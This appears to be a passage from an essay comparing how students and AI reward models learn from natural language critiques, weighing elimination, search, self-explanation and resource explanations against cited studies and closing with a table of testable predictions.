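Models have trouble linking facts that rarely appeared together in their training data. According to research that Lombrozo reviews, reasoning in steps helps them partly because each step links facts that did appear together. Writing out the steps of solving an equation can therefore help both a student and a model, but for different reasons. The student has less to hold in memory, while the model makes several easier inferences instead of one difficult one.

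The elimination view assumes that a learner remembers which ideas it has ruled out. A student who forgets that step two was right has to check it again, so forgetting weakens this view for students. VanLehn and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike Cascade, even the best students can't recall every step of a derivation. Later training can overwrite what a reward model has learned, but a developer can show it the same pair again.

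Memory may also affect how much a learner needs to explain. Lombrozo suggests that a system with very reliable memory might recall an answer that one with less reliable memory would have to work out. That would weaken the self-explanation view for reward models, though only for answers much like those they have already seen.

In Fyfe's experiments, similar feedback harmed children in a classroom but helped them when it came only from a computer. The elimination view can't explain this difference, but self-regard may. This weakens the elimination view for students but not for reward models.

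Motivation also complicates the sceptical view for students. If a comment encourages a student to study for longer, the extra time is part of the comment's effect, so an experiment that holds study time constant leaves out a real benefit. A developer decides how long a reward model trains, so holding training time constant is a fairer test for models than for students.

A student who reads a comment can use it at once and remember it for the next problem. A model can also use a critique in its prompt at once, but retaining it takes separate training because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. This weakens the self-explanation view for generative reward models, since writing reasons may help them judge without teaching them anything lasting.

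Training on critiques changes a reward model's parameters gradually instead of ruling out wrong hypotheses outright. Each update slightly weakens a preference for longer answers, for example, and removing it may take many critiques. Cascade can add an exact rule after one example, while the smallest first batch in Ye and Benton's story experiments had 3,000 critiques. The elimination view is therefore weaker for reward models than the calculation of hypotheses per comment suggests.

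Students and reward models have both learned a language before they receive any feedback, but most reward models start from language models that were also trained on a great deal of text about the subject. A student new to algebra may understand every word of "you have the wrong sign in step three" without knowing why the sign is wrong. A reward model has probably been trained on thousands of solved equations, so the same comment may only direct it to something it has already learned.

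This weakens the elimination view for reward models, because some of the information that seems to come from the comment was already in the model. It also means that sample efficiency doesn't count most of what the model has read. The Claude models' trouble with base-16 multiplication, even after feedback, illustrates how much can depend on familiar material. Researchers could test this by giving models and students critiques about an invented subject, written in a language they all know.

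### What each explanation requires

The evidence that students and reward models both learn faster from natural language feedback is stronger than the evidence that they do so for the same reasons. Cascade is the only one of the four computer models here that reproduces detailed student data, and it learns by adding explicit rules, which reward models don't do. Students and reward models would have to do the most similar things under the elimination view, and quite different things under the search view.

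| Explanation | What it needs of a student | What it needs of a reward model | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words carry more information | Understands the comment, remembers it and applies it to new problems | Links the comment to a feature of the answer and uses that feature in later judgments | Comments that name the deciding fault teach no more than a bare verdict |
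| Comments save searching | Would otherwise search long enough to lose time or overload working memory | Has to find good critiques by trial and error | Comments help just as much when the learner already has a good solution or critique to learn from |
| Learners explain to themselves | Knows enough to work out what the material leaves unsaid | Can write useful reasons, and judges better afterwards because of that practice | Learners gain as much from reading an explanation as from producing one |
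| Extra time, computing or a stronger teacher | Studies for longer or gets better teaching than the comparison group | Uses more computing or learns from a better-informed critic | The gain stays the same when time, computing and the teacher's knowledge are equal |

A result that counts against an explanation for one learner doesn't count against it for the other. For example, the search view can't explain the gains of scalar reward models, but it could still be right about a student who spends ten minutes looking for a mistake in step three.
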